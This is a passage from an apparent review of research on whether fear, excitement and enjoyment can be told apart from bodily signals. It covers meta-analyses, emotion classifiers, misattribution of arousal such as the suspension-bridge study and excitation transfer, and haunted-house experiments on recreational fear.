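Features of the experiments explained little of the variation in the results for fear. The type of participant and the proportion of men and women accounted for about 4% of it, and features such as the use of films or imagery for about 3%. However, fear barely changed heart rate in samples of students but raised it substantially in samples from the wider community. The effects might be smaller still if unpublished studies were included. When the researchers assumed that journals strongly favoured significant results, the average effect across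 measures fell from 0.47 to 0.35 for fear and from 0.32 to 0.18 for happiness.

Averages for single measures could miss a pattern that appears only when the measures are combined, so Siegel and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign cases to categories. It used the changes in several measures from each study to classify each case as one of the five emotions or the neutral condition. They split the cases into ten groups and tested the program on each group after training it on the other nine.

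The classifier labelled 31.5% of the 241 cases correctly. Labelling every case "anger" would have scored 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger. Guessing would score about 17% if the six categories were equally common. The classifier correctly labelled 4 of the 37 fear cases and 5 of the 39 happiness cases. It confused fear and happiness with each other only five times, mainly because it rarely used either label.

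That result counts against distinct patterns, but the analysis was a weak test of what a sensor could do. Each case was the average of a group of people in one experiment rather than a recording of one person. Most experiments recorded fewer than half of the measures, and an algorithm filled in the missing values. The researchers were also testing a theory that one of them developed, although their search and coding rules are public and the published averages do not depend on which theory is right.

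### The missing category

Siegel and colleagues found 111 effects for fear but only two for excitement, from two studies with 51 participants in total. Two were too few to analyse, so they left excitement out. Kreibig's 16 emotions included happiness, joy and anticipatory pleasure, but not excitement. Two of the broadest reviews of bodily patterns in emotion therefore contain almost no direct evidence on how fear and excitement differ.

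In 2022, Maciej Behnke and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 120 articles on positive emotions that treated excitement as one of 11 categories, separate from joy and amusement. They found that positive emotions produced weak and highly variable increases in autonomic activity, or none at all, and they presented their conclusions as hypotheses for later studies to test. These results give little reason to expect a reliable bodily sign of excitement. But the review covered only positive emotions, so it did not compare excitement with fear. That would require measuring both in the same people at similar strengths.

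Happiness is a poor substitute for excitement because researchers have used "happiness" for quite different states, and Siegel and colleagues usually accepted the original researchers' labels. Wu and colleagues took their positive film clips from a standard Chinese collection that labels them "happiness", but noted that all the clips were comedies and really elicited amusement. On Russell's map of feeling, contentment and excitement are both pleasant, but excitement involves far more arousal. If fear differs from a category that includes contentment, the reason could be that fear is unpleasant or that it involves more arousal.

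The experiment by Wu and colleagues avoids part of this problem. They showed 32 students amusing, frightening, anger-inducing and neutral clips, and the students rated the amusing and frightening ones as almost equally arousing (5.07 and 4.99 on a seven-point scale). Heart rate variability was about 155 milliseconds during amusement and 81 during fear, a difference that remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Average heart rate was 78 beats per minute for amusement and 83 for fear, but that difference was not significant after the correction.

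A pleasant and an unpleasant state can differ in the body even when people report similar arousal. But a difference found with amusement may not hold for excitement. Wu and colleagues interpret amusement as relaxing, whereas excited people are often about to do something. Laughter also disrupts breathing, which can itself change heart rate variability. A device trained to recognise amusement might well group an excited person with a frightened one.

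### One emotion, several patterns

Researchers can test whether fear has its own bodily pattern without comparing it to another emotion, by checking whether different fears affect the body in the same way. McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues did this in *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*. Participants watched 36 first-person videos, each 20 seconds long, and reported how much fear they felt. A third of the videos showed heights, a third spiders and a third social encounters. Each set ranged from mild to frightening; the heights videos, for example, included a walk down some stairs and a walk along the edge of a cliff. The researchers had usable skin conductance recordings from 95 people and heart recordings from 93.

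They then compared several statistical models that predicted reported fear from the bodily responses. The simplest used one rule for everyone in every situation, while others let the rule vary between people, between situations or both. The data strongly favoured a model in which the rule depended on the situation and also differed between people within each situation. Models that applied one rule to all three kinds of fear did much worse. Under the favoured model, a given rise in skin conductance could mean much more fear at a cliff edge but only slightly more during police questioning.

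Part of that model's advantage could come from one set of videos being scarier than another, because the model allowed both the typical level of fear and the relation between fear and the body to differ between situations. The videos were also mild compared with real danger. Still, these were favourable conditions for finding a general fear response, since the researchers used two of the measures most often linked to fear and asked the same people about all three situations.

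This variation between frightening situations matters to a designer as much as any difference between fear and excitement. A system that learned to estimate fear from people looking over cliffs could misjudge how frightened the same people were of a spider, even if nobody was excited in either situation.

### How supporters of distinct patterns reply

Robert Levenson, who worked on the 1983 experiment, argues that most laboratory methods are too weak. Looking at a photograph of a snake may produce only slight fear, and researchers often fail to check whether people felt the emotion or to record their responses when it was strongest. A distinct pattern might appear only when the emotion is stronger.

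Some of the evidence supports him. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, heart rate did not differ between frightening and neutral clips, and the researchers suggest that watching a film in a safe laboratory weakened the response. Students chose "fearful" for only 67% of the frightening clips, compared with "amused" for 96% of the comedies, so a weak average response to the frightening clips is not surprising.

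Siegel and colleagues respond that their ratings of how rigorously each study induced emotion did not explain the variation in bodily responses to fear. But a rigorous experiment can still induce only mild fear. They acknowledge that few studies reported how intensely people felt the emotion, so they could not test whether a clearer pattern emerges as fear grows stronger. Ethical limits on frightening volunteers make this hard to test in a laboratory.

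In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) studied the question in daily life. Participants wore heart sensors eight hours a day for about 14 days. A phone prompted them to report what they were feeling whenever the time between heartbeats changed by more than about 167 milliseconds over eight seconds, as long as they had not just moved. For someone with a resting rate of 75 beats per minute, an increase of that size would bring it to about 95. The researchers analysed data from 46 people.

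The researchers used a method that looks for recurring patterns in the bodily data without using the emotion words. It found between three and eight patterns per person, but these did not match the words one to one. People used each word for about two different patterns on average, and several words for each pattern. One participant used "excited" about equally often across most of their patterns. Studying everyday episodes answers the complaint that laboratory emotions are artificial. It only partly answers the complaint that they are weak, because everyday episodes are often mild too, and words such as "tired" and "calm" were common.

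Another reply is that researchers have measured too few bodily signals. Levenson has suggested that measuring stomach activity may help, and he, Kreibig and others have pointed to the overall resistance of the blood vessels. Siegel and colleagues had only one result for blood vessel resistance during fear, so they could not rule out that it distinguishes fear from other emotions. They doubt that more measures would reveal a distinct pattern for each emotion, given how much the existing ones vary, but they have not shown this.

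Kreibig responded to this variation by dividing the categories. She proposed that disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilation are different kinds, and her later work with colleagues suggested that heart rate rises in the first and falls in the second. One could divide fear in the same way, into fear of heights, fear of spiders and so on. Siegel and colleagues regard this as a more detailed version of the same mistake. In practice the two views differ little, because on either one a device would need information about the situation to interpret the signal.

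### Why a classifier can beat chance without finding a fear pattern

The reply most relevant to technology is that single measures are too crude and that classifiers succeed by combining many. Several research groups have trained programs that identify emotions from bodily signals better than chance, and some cite this as evidence of distinct bodily patterns.

The programs do succeed, but the patterns they find have not carried over from one experiment to another. Siegel and colleagues give the example of two studies, published in 2010 and 2013, that used the same music and films to induce emotions. Both found combinations of autonomic measures that separated the emotions, but the combinations were different. Differences in method are an unlikely explanation, and each program had apparently learned patterns specific to its own participants.

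A program can tell fear from excitement perfectly within each person even if people share no pattern. Suppose one person's heart rate rises by 10 beats per minute in fear and by 4 in excitement, and a second person's does the reverse. A program trained on the first person can be right every time by labeling rises above 7 as fear and rises below 7 as excitement. A program trained on the second can do the same with the labels swapped. A researcher who averaged the two accuracies would report 100%. But the first program would be wrong every time about the second person, and the average rise across both people is 7 for both emotions.

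Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, examined this kind of success using the daily-life recordings from Hoemann and colleagues. They first used supervised learning, in which a program sees the correct labels during training. For each of the 46 participants, they trained a separate program to predict which of that person's three most common emotion words went with a set of heart measurements. They tested each program on moments it had not seen, but only from the same person.

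The programs were right 47.1% of the time on average. People used some of the three words more often than others, so always guessing the most common one could be right more than 33% of the time. To find out how well the programs would do with no real information, the researchers retrained them 1,000 times on shuffled labels. The true result was in the top 5% of those scores, so the heart measurements contained some information about the words.

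They then compared this with the unsupervised results, in which a program had grouped the same recordings by similarity without seeing any labels. Most groups contained a mixture of words, even among participants whose words the supervised program predicted with 74% to 82% accuracy. If each word corresponded to a clear bodily state, the groups should have matched the words. Azari and colleagues found the same mismatch in brain scans of 16 people who imagined happy, sad and frightening scenes. The supervised program was right 46% of the time, against 33% by chance, but the unsupervised method found only one group for half of the participants.

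A supervised program uses any difference that helps it assign the labels, even one that is small compared with everything else going on in the body. An unsupervised program finds the largest or most regular differences, which may have nothing to do with emotion. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that emotion categories are absent from the body, and Azari and colleagues acknowledge that the labels could refer to real states that the recordings were too noisy or too sparse to reveal. Nor does above-chance accuracy show that the categories are distinct bodily states, because it requires only a slight difference that holds within the data analyzed.

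Karen Quigley co-wrote this paper and those by Hoemann, McVeigh and Siegel and their colleagues, and many of their other authors overlap too, so the four studies don't independently confirm one another. The mismatch between the 2010 and 2013 patterns is useful partly because other groups collected those data.

A program could still be useful without a universal pattern if it learned one person's responses in one setting and was used only there. But Hoemann and colleagues point out that fear can be pleasant, for example on a roller coaster, so even a program that correctly detected a rider's fear would not show that the rider wanted the ride to stop.

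## Can people mistake the source of their own arousal?

If a sensor cannot distinguish fear from excitement, a researcher can ask people how they feel. Cuve and colleagues and Gargano and colleagues both did this, and judged the bodily signals by how well they matched the answers. The comparison is fair only if the answers and the signals are wrong for different reasons. A rider still shaken from one ride will start the next with a raised heart rate, and the leftover arousal might also change how the rider rates the second ride. Psychologists have studied this possibility since the 1960s as misattribution of arousal, which means mistaking the cause of one's arousal.

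### The adrenaline experiment

In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed the two-factor theory, in which an emotion requires physiological arousal and an explanation for it, which people take from their situation. Someone whose heart is pounding on a roller coaster would feel fear if they attributed it to danger, and excitement if they attributed it to fun. People who already know why they are aroused don't need to look for a reason, so the theory predicts that other people's moods will influence them less.

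To test this, Schachter and Singer told students that the study was about how a vitamin called Suproxin affected eyesight. They injected some students with adrenaline, which raises heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, and others with a placebo. They told one adrenaline group what to expect, told a second nothing, and warned a third about false symptoms such as a headache. Each student then waited with an actor posing as another participant. With some students, the actor was playful and threw balls of scrap paper as if they were basketballs. With others, he became angry over a questionnaire full of personal questions.

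With the playful actor, the misinformed students were the most euphoric, followed by the uninformed, the placebo group and the correctly informed. With the angry actor, where there was no misinformed group, the uninformed students were the angriest, followed by the placebo group and the correctly informed. As the theory predicted, students on adrenaline took on more of the actor's mood when they didn't know why they were aroused.

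The placebo group's results fit the theory less well. These students had received no adrenaline, so they should have shown the least emotion, but they showed more than the informed students, who had received it. Waiting after an unfamiliar injection may have been arousing in itself. The students' own mood ratings were also weak evidence. The uninformed and placebo groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and even the students who had waited with the angry actor rated themselves as more happy than irritated on average.

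Schachter and Ladd Wheeler got a clearer result the same year. They gave people adrenaline, a placebo or chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug that dampens sympathetic activity, and then showed them a short comic film. The adrenaline group showed the most amusement and the chlorpromazine group the least. But chlorpromazine is also a sedative, so that group may have laughed less because they were drowsy.

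### Attempts to repeat it

In 1979 Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the playful version. They gave students adrenaline or a placebo and told them to expect symptoms unrelated to arousal. The playful actor produced no more euphoria than an actor who behaved neutrally, and the students on adrenaline were no more open to his influence than those on the placebo.

Also in 1979, Christina Maslach used hypnosis instead of a drug. She told hypnotized participants that they would become aroused at a certain cue and forget why. They then met a cheerful or an angry actor, and reported negative feelings in both cases. Maslach acknowledged that there are more words for negative emotions than for positive ones, which may have biased the reports toward the negative.

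Dienstbier (1979), in *Attraction Increases and Decreases as a Function of Emotion-Attribution*, took these two studies to mean that unexplained arousal is somewhat unpleasant rather than neutral. If so, people cannot turn it into just any emotion the situation suggests. Someone whose heart is racing for no apparent reason is likely to worry about it.

Rainer Reisenzein reviewed two decades of research on Schachter's theory of emotion in 1983. He found no convincing evidence that emotions require arousal, or that people create an emotion by labelling arousal they can't explain. He thought the evidence supported only the claim that arousal can intensify an emotion, and that this effect depends partly on what people think caused the arousal. Researchers who rely on ratings can therefore misjudge how strongly someone likes an experience, even when they are right about whether the person likes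 it.

### The suspension bridge

In the most famous study of misattribution, *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, Dutton and Aron (1974) compared two bridges over the Capilano River near Vancouver. One was a swaying suspension bridge 230 feet above rocks and rapids, and the other was a firm cedar bridge ten feet above a stream. They asked 30 men to rate their fear while crossing. The average rating was 65 out of 100 on the suspension bridge and 3 on the cedar bridge.

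An attractive female interviewer approached other men aged 18 to 35 as they crossed. She asked each to write a short story about a picture of a woman, then offered her phone number in case he wanted to hear more about the study. Men on the suspension bridge wrote stories with more sexual content, averaging 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.41 on the cedar bridge. Of the men who took her number, half of those from the suspension bridge called her, compared with one in eight from the cedar bridge. With a male interviewer, the results did not differ significantly between the bridges. The average story scores with him were 0.80 and 0.61, which are impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so the paper must contain a mistake in either the scores or the description of the scale.

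The men had chosen which bridge to cross. The suspension bridge was a tourist attraction, and men who seek out a frightening bridge may also be more willing to phone a stranger. To address this problem, Dutton and Aron ran a second study using only the suspension bridge. A female interviewer approached some men on the bridge and others in a small park at least ten minutes after they had crossed, when their arousal should have faded.

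| | Men on the suspension bridge | Comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| First study: accepted the number | 18 of 23 | 16 of 22 |
| First study: called | 9 of 18 | 2 of 16 |
| Second study: accepted the number | 20 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Second study: called | 13 of 20 | 7 of 19 |

Dutton and Aron reported a significant difference in calls in the second study, but they had divided the seven callers in the park by 23 instead of by the 19 men who had accepted the number. Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at first fright*, found the error and recalculated the p-value as 0.08, which is not significant. Counting everyone who agreed to fill in the questionnaire, whether or not he took the number, gives 13 of 25 on the bridge against 7 of 25 in the park and almost the same p-value. The difference in calls is still in the same direction as in the first study, and the difference in the stories was significant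 in both studies. But the second study didn't assign men at random either, and those who lingered in the park may have differed from those the interviewer stopped on the bridge.

Szczucka also objects that the men knew why their hearts were racing, whereas the two-factor theory allows misattribution only when the real cause is unclear. Dutton and Aron had anticipated this objection and argued that people can relabel a strong emotion as attraction even when its cause is obvious. Another objection is that the men's arousal from the bridge had presumably gone by the time they phoned, so it could have affected the calls only by leaving a lasting impression of the interviewer.

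In a third study, Dutton and Aron assigned participants at random. Each of 80 male students met an attractive woman posing as another volunteer and flipped a coin to decide whether he would receive a painful electric shock or a mild one. While they waited, the men rated how much they would like to ask her out and to kiss her. Those expecting the painful shock averaged about 3.6 on a five-point scale, and those expecting the mild one averaged 2.8. Whether the woman expected a painful shock made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the men were responding to her distress.

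Random assignment removes the selection problem, but not every rival explanation. Another 20 men waited for the painful shock with a male partner and reported more anxiety than those who waited with the woman (3.8 compared with about 3.1). Dutton and Aron suggested that the men with a female partner had relabelled some of their anxiety as attraction. Kenrick and Cialdini (1977), in *Romantic attraction*, proposed instead that the other person's presence may reduce fear and that people are attracted to whoever makes them feel better, in which case the men did not mistake the source of their arousal.

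### Does arousal make other people more attractive?

Dienstbier tested misattribution against the idea that company brings relief. He blindfolded students in a dental chair and had an experimenter turn it slowly, supposedly to study their sense of balance. For a randomly chosen group, the chair suddenly tipped back 35 degrees while a heavy brass plate crashed onto a steel one. Afterwards, the students rated the experimenter in what they believed was a confidential evaluation.

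Startled men liked a female experimenter more than unstartled men did, but liked a male experimenter less. Startled women liked the same male experimenter more than unstartled women did, so he was not simply unlikeable. The differences were between half a point and one point on nine-point scales, and ratings of the experimenters' competence and intelligence did not change significantly. If the startled men had liked the female experimenter because her company relieved them, they should have liked the male experimenter more as well. Dienstbier ran the three studies separately, so the comparison between them is informal.

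His later studies make the result harder to explain as misattribution. When he gave students a pill or a noise to blame for their arousal, the effect of the startle on liking barely shrank. A delay between the startle and the rating did reduce attraction, so timing seems to have mattered more than what the students thought had aroused them.

Gregory White and colleagues found a similar two-way effect in 1981. Men who had exercised harder before watching a video of a woman found her more attractive if she had been made up to look attractive, and less attractive if she had been made up to look unattractive. In a second experiment, positive and negative recordings had similar effects, so whether the earlier experience was pleasant did not seem to matter.

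In four other studies with frightening procedures (Kenrick et al., 1979), participants correctly attributed their arousal to the experiment, and fear did not increase attraction in any of them. Szczucka notes that Riordan and Tedeschi (1983) also failed to reproduce the laboratory result. But *Arousal and Attraction* (Allen, Kenrick and colleagues, 1989), two of whose researchers had worked on the four failed studies, did report greater attraction among frightened participants, using a method based on the 1974 study. Drawing people's attention to the real source of their arousal did not remove the effect. The paper concluded that the effect does not require misattribution and that arousal strengthens whatever response is already most likely in the situation, which it called response facilitation.

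Foster et al. (1998), in a paper also titled *Arousal and Attraction*, combined the results of experiments that manipulated arousal. On average, arousal affected attraction even when its source was fairly clear. They also reviewed experiments that varied how clear the source was, and these suggested that the effect was stronger when people were less sure where their arousal came from. They propose that arousal automatically influences the judgement, and that people then correct for it if they know its source. In their own experiment, keeping people mentally busy interfered with this correction. If they are right, someone rating a game while still playing it would be especially prone to the error.

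Recent direct tests of the bridge study seem to be rare. The entry *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety* in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists only the failed attempt from 1979, although it omits the 1989 experiments. In *Distinguishing arousal from novelty and challenge in initial romantic attraction*, Lewandowski and Aron (2004) randomly paired strangers and found more attraction after highly arousing activities than after calmer ones. But the arousal came from the partners' own interaction, so people who attributed some of it to their partner weren't clearly mistaken.

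Stinson, Hoplock and Huang (2021) tested whether the effect differs between people, in two experiments with 117 and 401 participants. When arousal or its influence was stronger, people with higher self-esteem were much more eager to connect with a new social partner than people with lower self-esteem were. An average across all participants could hide opposite effects in different people, and whether a small study finds the effect might depend partly on who took part.

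### Excitation transfer

Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer, which he began to develop around 1970, explains how one event can intensify the reaction to the next. Bodily arousal fades slowly after an event ends, so if a second event begins soon enough, the leftover arousal adds to the new arousal. The person is now paying attention to the second event, so they attribute all of the arousal to it and react more strongly. The two events need not be related or equally pleasant. For example, leftover arousal from fear could make a joke funnier, and arousal from delight could make an insult more infuriating.

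The theory predicts that the error should be largest when people are still aroused from exercise but think they have recovered. Immediately after exercise, they know why their hearts are racing and can discount it. Much later, they have no arousal left to transfer. Joanne Cantor, Zillmann and Jennings Bryant tested this in 1975 by showing people an erotic film at one of these three stages. People in the middle stage reported more arousal from the film than people in the other two, and rated its artistic qualities more highly.

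A researcher can't rule out carry-over by asking people whether they have calmed down, because the people most affected would say they had. A heart monitor could detect the leftover arousal if the researcher also recorded each person's resting heart rate for comparison.

### Relabelling anxiety as excitement

People can also relabel their arousal on purpose. In *Get Excited* (2014), Alison Wood Brooks had some participants say aloud that they were excited, and others that they were anxious, before singing in a karaoke game in front of a stranger. The game scored the first group's singing at about 80% on average and the second group's at about 53%. In other experiments, people who said they were excited gave more persuasive speeches than people who said they were calm, and people told to get excited did better on a mathematics test than people told to stay calm.

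Heart rate did not differ significantly between the karaoke groups, although those who had called themselves excited reported feeling more excited. This fits the small average effects on the body that Zaehringer and colleagues found when people rethought a negative emotion. A heart-rate sensor would not have detected the change in how the karaoke singers felt, whereas in excitation transfer both the bodily signal and the reported feeling change.

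Brooks measured performance and feelings, not preference. Someone who sings better after calling their nerves excitement may still not want to do karaoke again. The participants may also have reported more excitement partly because they had just been told to say they were excited.

### When a rating and a sensor share an error

Suppose a man steps off a roller coaster with his heart beating 32 times a minute faster than at rest, and that this excess halves every two minutes. He watches one comedy clip two minutes later and another at six minutes. The excess is 16 beats a minute for the first clip and 4 for the second. If each clip adds 5 of its own, his heart rate is 21 above rest during the first and 9 during the second. If the leftover arousal also makes the first clip seem funnier, he will rate it more highly. His heart rate and his rating would then both indicate that he prefers the first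 clip, although without the ride he might have liked them equally.

The same error can produce a correlation across many clips. Suppose that the sensor records A + R, where A is the arousal a clip causes and R is the arousal left over from earlier. The rating is L + cR, where L is how much the person really likes the clip and c is how strongly leftover arousal raises the rating. If A, L and R are unrelated and vary by the same amount, the expected correlation between sensor and rating is

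c ÷ √(2 × (1 + c²))

The correlation between the sensor reading and the rating is 0.5 when c = 1 and about 0.2 when c = 0.3, even though the sensor reading is unrelated to liking in both cases. The rating does track liking, but less well as c grows. A researcher who saw the two agree could therefore trust a sensor that doesn't measure liking.

The formula assumes that leftover arousal always raises the rating. In the experiments by Dienstbier and by White and colleagues, it raised ratings of some people and lowered ratings of others. For disliked clips, c would be negative, and in a set balanced between liked and disliked clips, the two effects would roughly cancel. The false agreement would be strongest in a test of mostly liked items, where arousal also looks most like a measure of liking.

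There is moderate evidence that arousal from one source can change a rating of something else. The meta-analysis and several randomised experiments support this, but other experiments did not find the effect, and most of the evidence concerns attraction to strangers, often among male students. The idea that people must be wrong about the source has less support, since the effect can occur when they know it. This dispute hardly matters for measurement, because leftover arousal would affect both the sensor and the rating either way. The false agreement between sensor and rating is an inference from these findings. Dutton and Aron, for example, did not record heart rate or skin conductance, so their data cannot show how closely a sensor would have matched the men's ratings. Waiting before asking people to choose might reduce the problem, although the phone calls, if the effect was real, suggest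 that a first impression can outlast the arousal that shaped it.

Believing that one is aroused may also affect a rating. In 1966 Stuart Valins showed men photographs of half-naked women while playing sounds that he said were the men's own heartbeats. The sounds were fake, and Valins had decided in advance which photographs would seem to change a man's heart rate. A control group heard the same sounds but was told they were meaningless noise. The men who thought they were hearing their heartbeats rated the chosen photographs as more attractive. Critics replied that these men may have guessed what Valins wanted, or looked longer at those photographs. Still, a device that shows users their heart rate before they give a rating could create some of the agreement between heart rate and ratings that its designers hope to find.

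## Can people want and enjoy being frightened?

Some people pay to be frightened. Psychologists call this recreational fear. According to an article in AngloFiles (2023), it means seeking out activities that cause negative emotions and expecting to enjoy those emotions.

In a survey of Americans by Mathias Clasen and colleagues, 55% said they enjoyed horror, 28% said they did not and 17% were undecided, according to The Psychologist. People who loved horror and people who hated it expected to feel similar levels of fear during scary entertainment, but those who loved it expected much more joy. Two people could therefore be equally afraid of a film and make opposite choices about seeing it. The survey relied on predictions rather than measurements of fear, and people who avoid horror may misjudge how frightened they would be.

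### A haunted house in Denmark

Clasen belongs to the Recreational Fear Lab at Aarhus University, which runs experiments at Dystopia, a commercial haunted house in the Danish town of Vejle. Visitors walk through nearly 50 rooms while actors leap out at them or chase them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*. For *Playing With Fear* (2020), Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues fitted 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 with heart rate monitors and filmed them at the most frightening points.

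After they came out, the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment for the whole house and for three particular scares, one of which involved a chainsaw-wielding man in a pig's head (Warren, 2020, *Not too scary, not too tame*). Across the three scares, enjoyment rose with fear up to a fear rating of about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9 and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

The heart recordings also showed that fear rose linearly with large-scale fluctuations in heart rate, meaning slower changes over the course of the visit. Visitors with more small-scale fluctuations, which last only a few seconds, enjoyed themselves more up to a point, beyond which enjoyment fell (an inverted U). Neither result concerns average heart rate, so the study does not show that a moderately fast heartbeat is a sign of enjoyment.

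Fear is hard to use as a measure of enjoyment when the relationship between them is an inverted U. Suppose a visitor's enjoyment equals 8 − (fear − 6)² ÷ 6, a formula invented for illustration. Enjoyment rises from 6.5 to 8 as fear goes from 3 to 6, then falls back to 6.5 as fear goes from 6 to 9. A designer would need to know where the peak is to tell whether more fear would help.

The peak probably differs between people. A scare of 6 would be too much for someone whose peak is at 3 and too tame for someone whose peak is at 8. Aarhus University's *Recreational Fear 101* says everyone has their own "sweet spot", but three ratings per visitor are too few to locate each person's peak reliably. The Psychologist reports that in another study at Dystopia, visitors who tried to maximise their fear were as satisfied as those who tried to minimise it.

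Andersen and colleagues recruited people who were already visiting the attraction, according to Aarhus University's *New Publication*. People who hate being frightened had probably stayed away. In the general population, enjoyment might peak at a much lower level of fear, and for some people it might fall from the first scare. The researchers also did not control how frightened each visitor was, so something else, such as how absorbed people were in the story, could have affected both fear and enjoyment.

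### Excitement and enjoyment can differ

People who seek out fear may find it more exciting than enjoyable. Kiss, Deak and colleagues (2024) tried to separate excitement from enjoyment in *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film*. They showed 558 people ten horror clips online, each 20 to 30 seconds long, and asked them to rate each clip from 1 to 5 for fearfulness, realness, disgust, enjoyment and excitement. By excitement, they meant an increase in arousal.

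People who found the clips more frightening also found them more exciting and more enjoyable, but the link with excitement was stronger. With the other ratings and several personality traits held constant, a one standard deviation increase in fearfulness was associated with increases of 0.52 standard deviations in excitement and 0.22 in enjoyment. Disgust was associated with lower enjoyment (−0.17) but had no significant relation to excitement.

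The averages for different kinds of horror show the same gap between excitement and enjoyment. Psychological horror clips scored 3.83 for excitement and monster clips scored 3.12, but their enjoyment scores were almost identical (2.96 and 2.95). A perfect measure of excitement would have ranked the psychological clips higher, even though viewers enjoyed both kinds about equally.

This was a survey rather than an experiment, and it included no bodily measures, so "excitement" here means the arousal people reported feeling. Kiss and colleagues recruited mainly through film groups on social media, and 451 of the 558 participants already watched horror. Another 35 people declined to watch the clips. The researchers fitted straight lines to the data, so they could not have found an inverted U like the one at Dystopia.

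### Pleasant and unpleasant fear at a museum

A more direct test is to frighten people in the same way and compare the bodily responses of those who enjoyed it and those who did not. Researchers did this at a museum exhibition on the science of fear. Participants went through a realistic fear course and then marked how they had felt on a grid of pleasantness and arousal. Most of those who felt highly aroused enjoyed the course, even though it was designed to scare them. Of the 49 people on the grid, 33 reported pleasant high arousal, 9 reported unpleasant high arousal, and 7 felt pleasant and calm.

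The researchers took saliva samples before and after the course to measure cortisol, a stress hormone, and alpha-amylase, a digestive enzyme that the autonomic nervous system controls. Alpha-amylase rose markedly in the nine people who had found their arousal unpleasant but did not rise in the 33 who had found it pleasant. Cortisol did not show this pattern.

If other researchers confirmed the result, alpha-amylase would show whether arousal is unpleasant, which skin conductance does not. But the key group had only nine people, so one or two unusual saliva samples could have produced much of the average rise. In *The Beneficial or Harmful Effects of Computer Game Stress on Cognitive Functions*, alpha-amylase rose after a frightening computer game, but also after a running game and a fighting game that the researchers chose as exciting, and it fell after a puzzle game. That looks more like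 a response to arousal of any kind than to unpleasant arousal in particular, unless the players disliked all three games that raised it.

Two other experiments failed to link the enzyme to threat. In *Dawn of the dread*, it rose over a session in virtual reality, with no overall difference between people who saw spiders, contamination or neutral scenes. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel had higher levels after a session with electric shocks, but also after a session with vibrations in place of the shocks. Neither experiment compared people who liked a fright with people who disliked it, so they do not directly contradict the museum result, but they show that the enzyme can rise without any special threat. *Salivary Alpha Amylase as a Noninvasive Biomarker for Dental Fear* notes that both branches of the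 autonomic nervous system can raise it, which may be one reason.

### Why fear can be enjoyable

Perhaps the most obvious explanation is that people enjoy fear when they know they are safe. Aarhus University suggests that a safe context lets people enjoy frightening activities and learn from them about possible dangers. In one of the studies it describes, 32% of participants liked horror only in certain contexts, for instance with trusted friends. But participants in the survey by Kiss and colleagues enjoyed clips more when they seemed more real, so feeling safe cannot simply mean noticing that the threat is fake. Horror may work best when viewers briefly believe in the threat and then remember that they are safe.

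Being with friends also makes sensor readings harder to interpret. *Pandora's Box* (2022) describes a study by Sarah Tashjian and colleagues in which 156 people wore skin conductance sensors in a haunted house. People who went with friends had higher arousal than people who went with strangers. The article advises readers who dislike being scared not to go with a friend. That advice assumes the extra arousal was fear, but friends could also have made the visit more exciting. Participants rated how frightened they were, but those ratings do not show whether people with friends had more fun.

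Another explanation is that people enjoy the relief when the danger ends. Zillmann applied his theory of excitation transfer to frightening films, arguing that arousal left over from the frightening part intensifies the euphoria that follows. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* (Martin, 2019) describes an experiment in which people watched programmes that varied in how suspenseful they were and whether the ending resolved the suspense. People liked suspenseful programmes more when the ending resolved the suspense, which supports Zillmann. But suspense also made unresolved programmes somewhat more appealing, so relief cannot be the whole explanation.

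If relief is a large part of the pleasure, bodily arousal and enjoyment will peak at different times. In a horror film, the viewer's heart might beat fastest while the killer is outside the door, but the viewer might feel best a minute later, when the killer has gone. A researcher who used heart rate to judge enjoyment of each scene would then attribute the pleasure to the frightening scene rather than to the relief that followed. Asking viewers to rate the whole film at the end would not reveal the mistake, because the rating would cover both scenes.

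Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, propose that people enjoy an optimal level of uncertainty. They start from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce the errors in its predictions. On their account, people feel good when they reduce these errors faster than expected, and bad when they reduce them more slowly. The most rewarding film would therefore be unpredictable enough to leave viewers something to work out, but not so chaotic that they can't improve their predictions.

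That would explain the sweet spot at Dystopia, and why horror films combine familiar formulas with surprises. It would also explain why experienced fans look for films that break the rules, such as *The Blair Witch Project*, which never shows a clear threat or offers a resolution. But Miller and colleagues offer the theory partly to explain the sweet spot, so that finding is weak evidence for it. A better test would measure uncertainty separately from fear, for example by asking viewers to predict when the next scare will come, and check whether enjoyment rises when their predictions improve faster than they expected.

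Psychologist Paul Rozin proposed that people can enjoy their own negative reactions when they know the body is reacting to a danger that isn't real, which he called "benign masochism". For example, someone who likes very hot chillies enjoys a burn that would normally signal injury because they know it isn't harming them. Kiss and colleagues describe the hypothesis differently, saying that horror films help people prepare for real threats. That might explain why a taste for horror is useful, but not why the experience is pleasant at the time.

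If Rozin is right, the alarm is part of the appeal. A ride that slowed down whenever it detected alarm would then spoil the experience for people who came for that feeling, while sparing those who wanted to get off. To serve both groups, the sensor would need to distinguish riders who believe they are in danger from riders who know they are safe, and both might have the same racing heart.

These explanations are compatible, and different people may enjoy fear for different reasons. It is hard to predict from personality who will enjoy it. Martin found that studies did not consistently link being a horror fan to sensation seeking, the pursuit of novel and intense experiences, though researchers have often expected such a link. In the survey by Kiss and colleagues, sensation seeking did not significantly predict excitement or enjoyment after controlling for the other factors.

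### Preferring calm

People also strongly prefer many things that hardly arouse them, such as lying down after a long day, taking a warm bath or sitting quietly with someone they love. In *The effects of anxiety on taste perception*, a relaxing video averaged 78.9 for pleasantness and 28.3 for arousal, while a video meant to cause anxiety averaged 22.1 and 78.4. Ranking the two videos by arousal would reverse their order of pleasantness.

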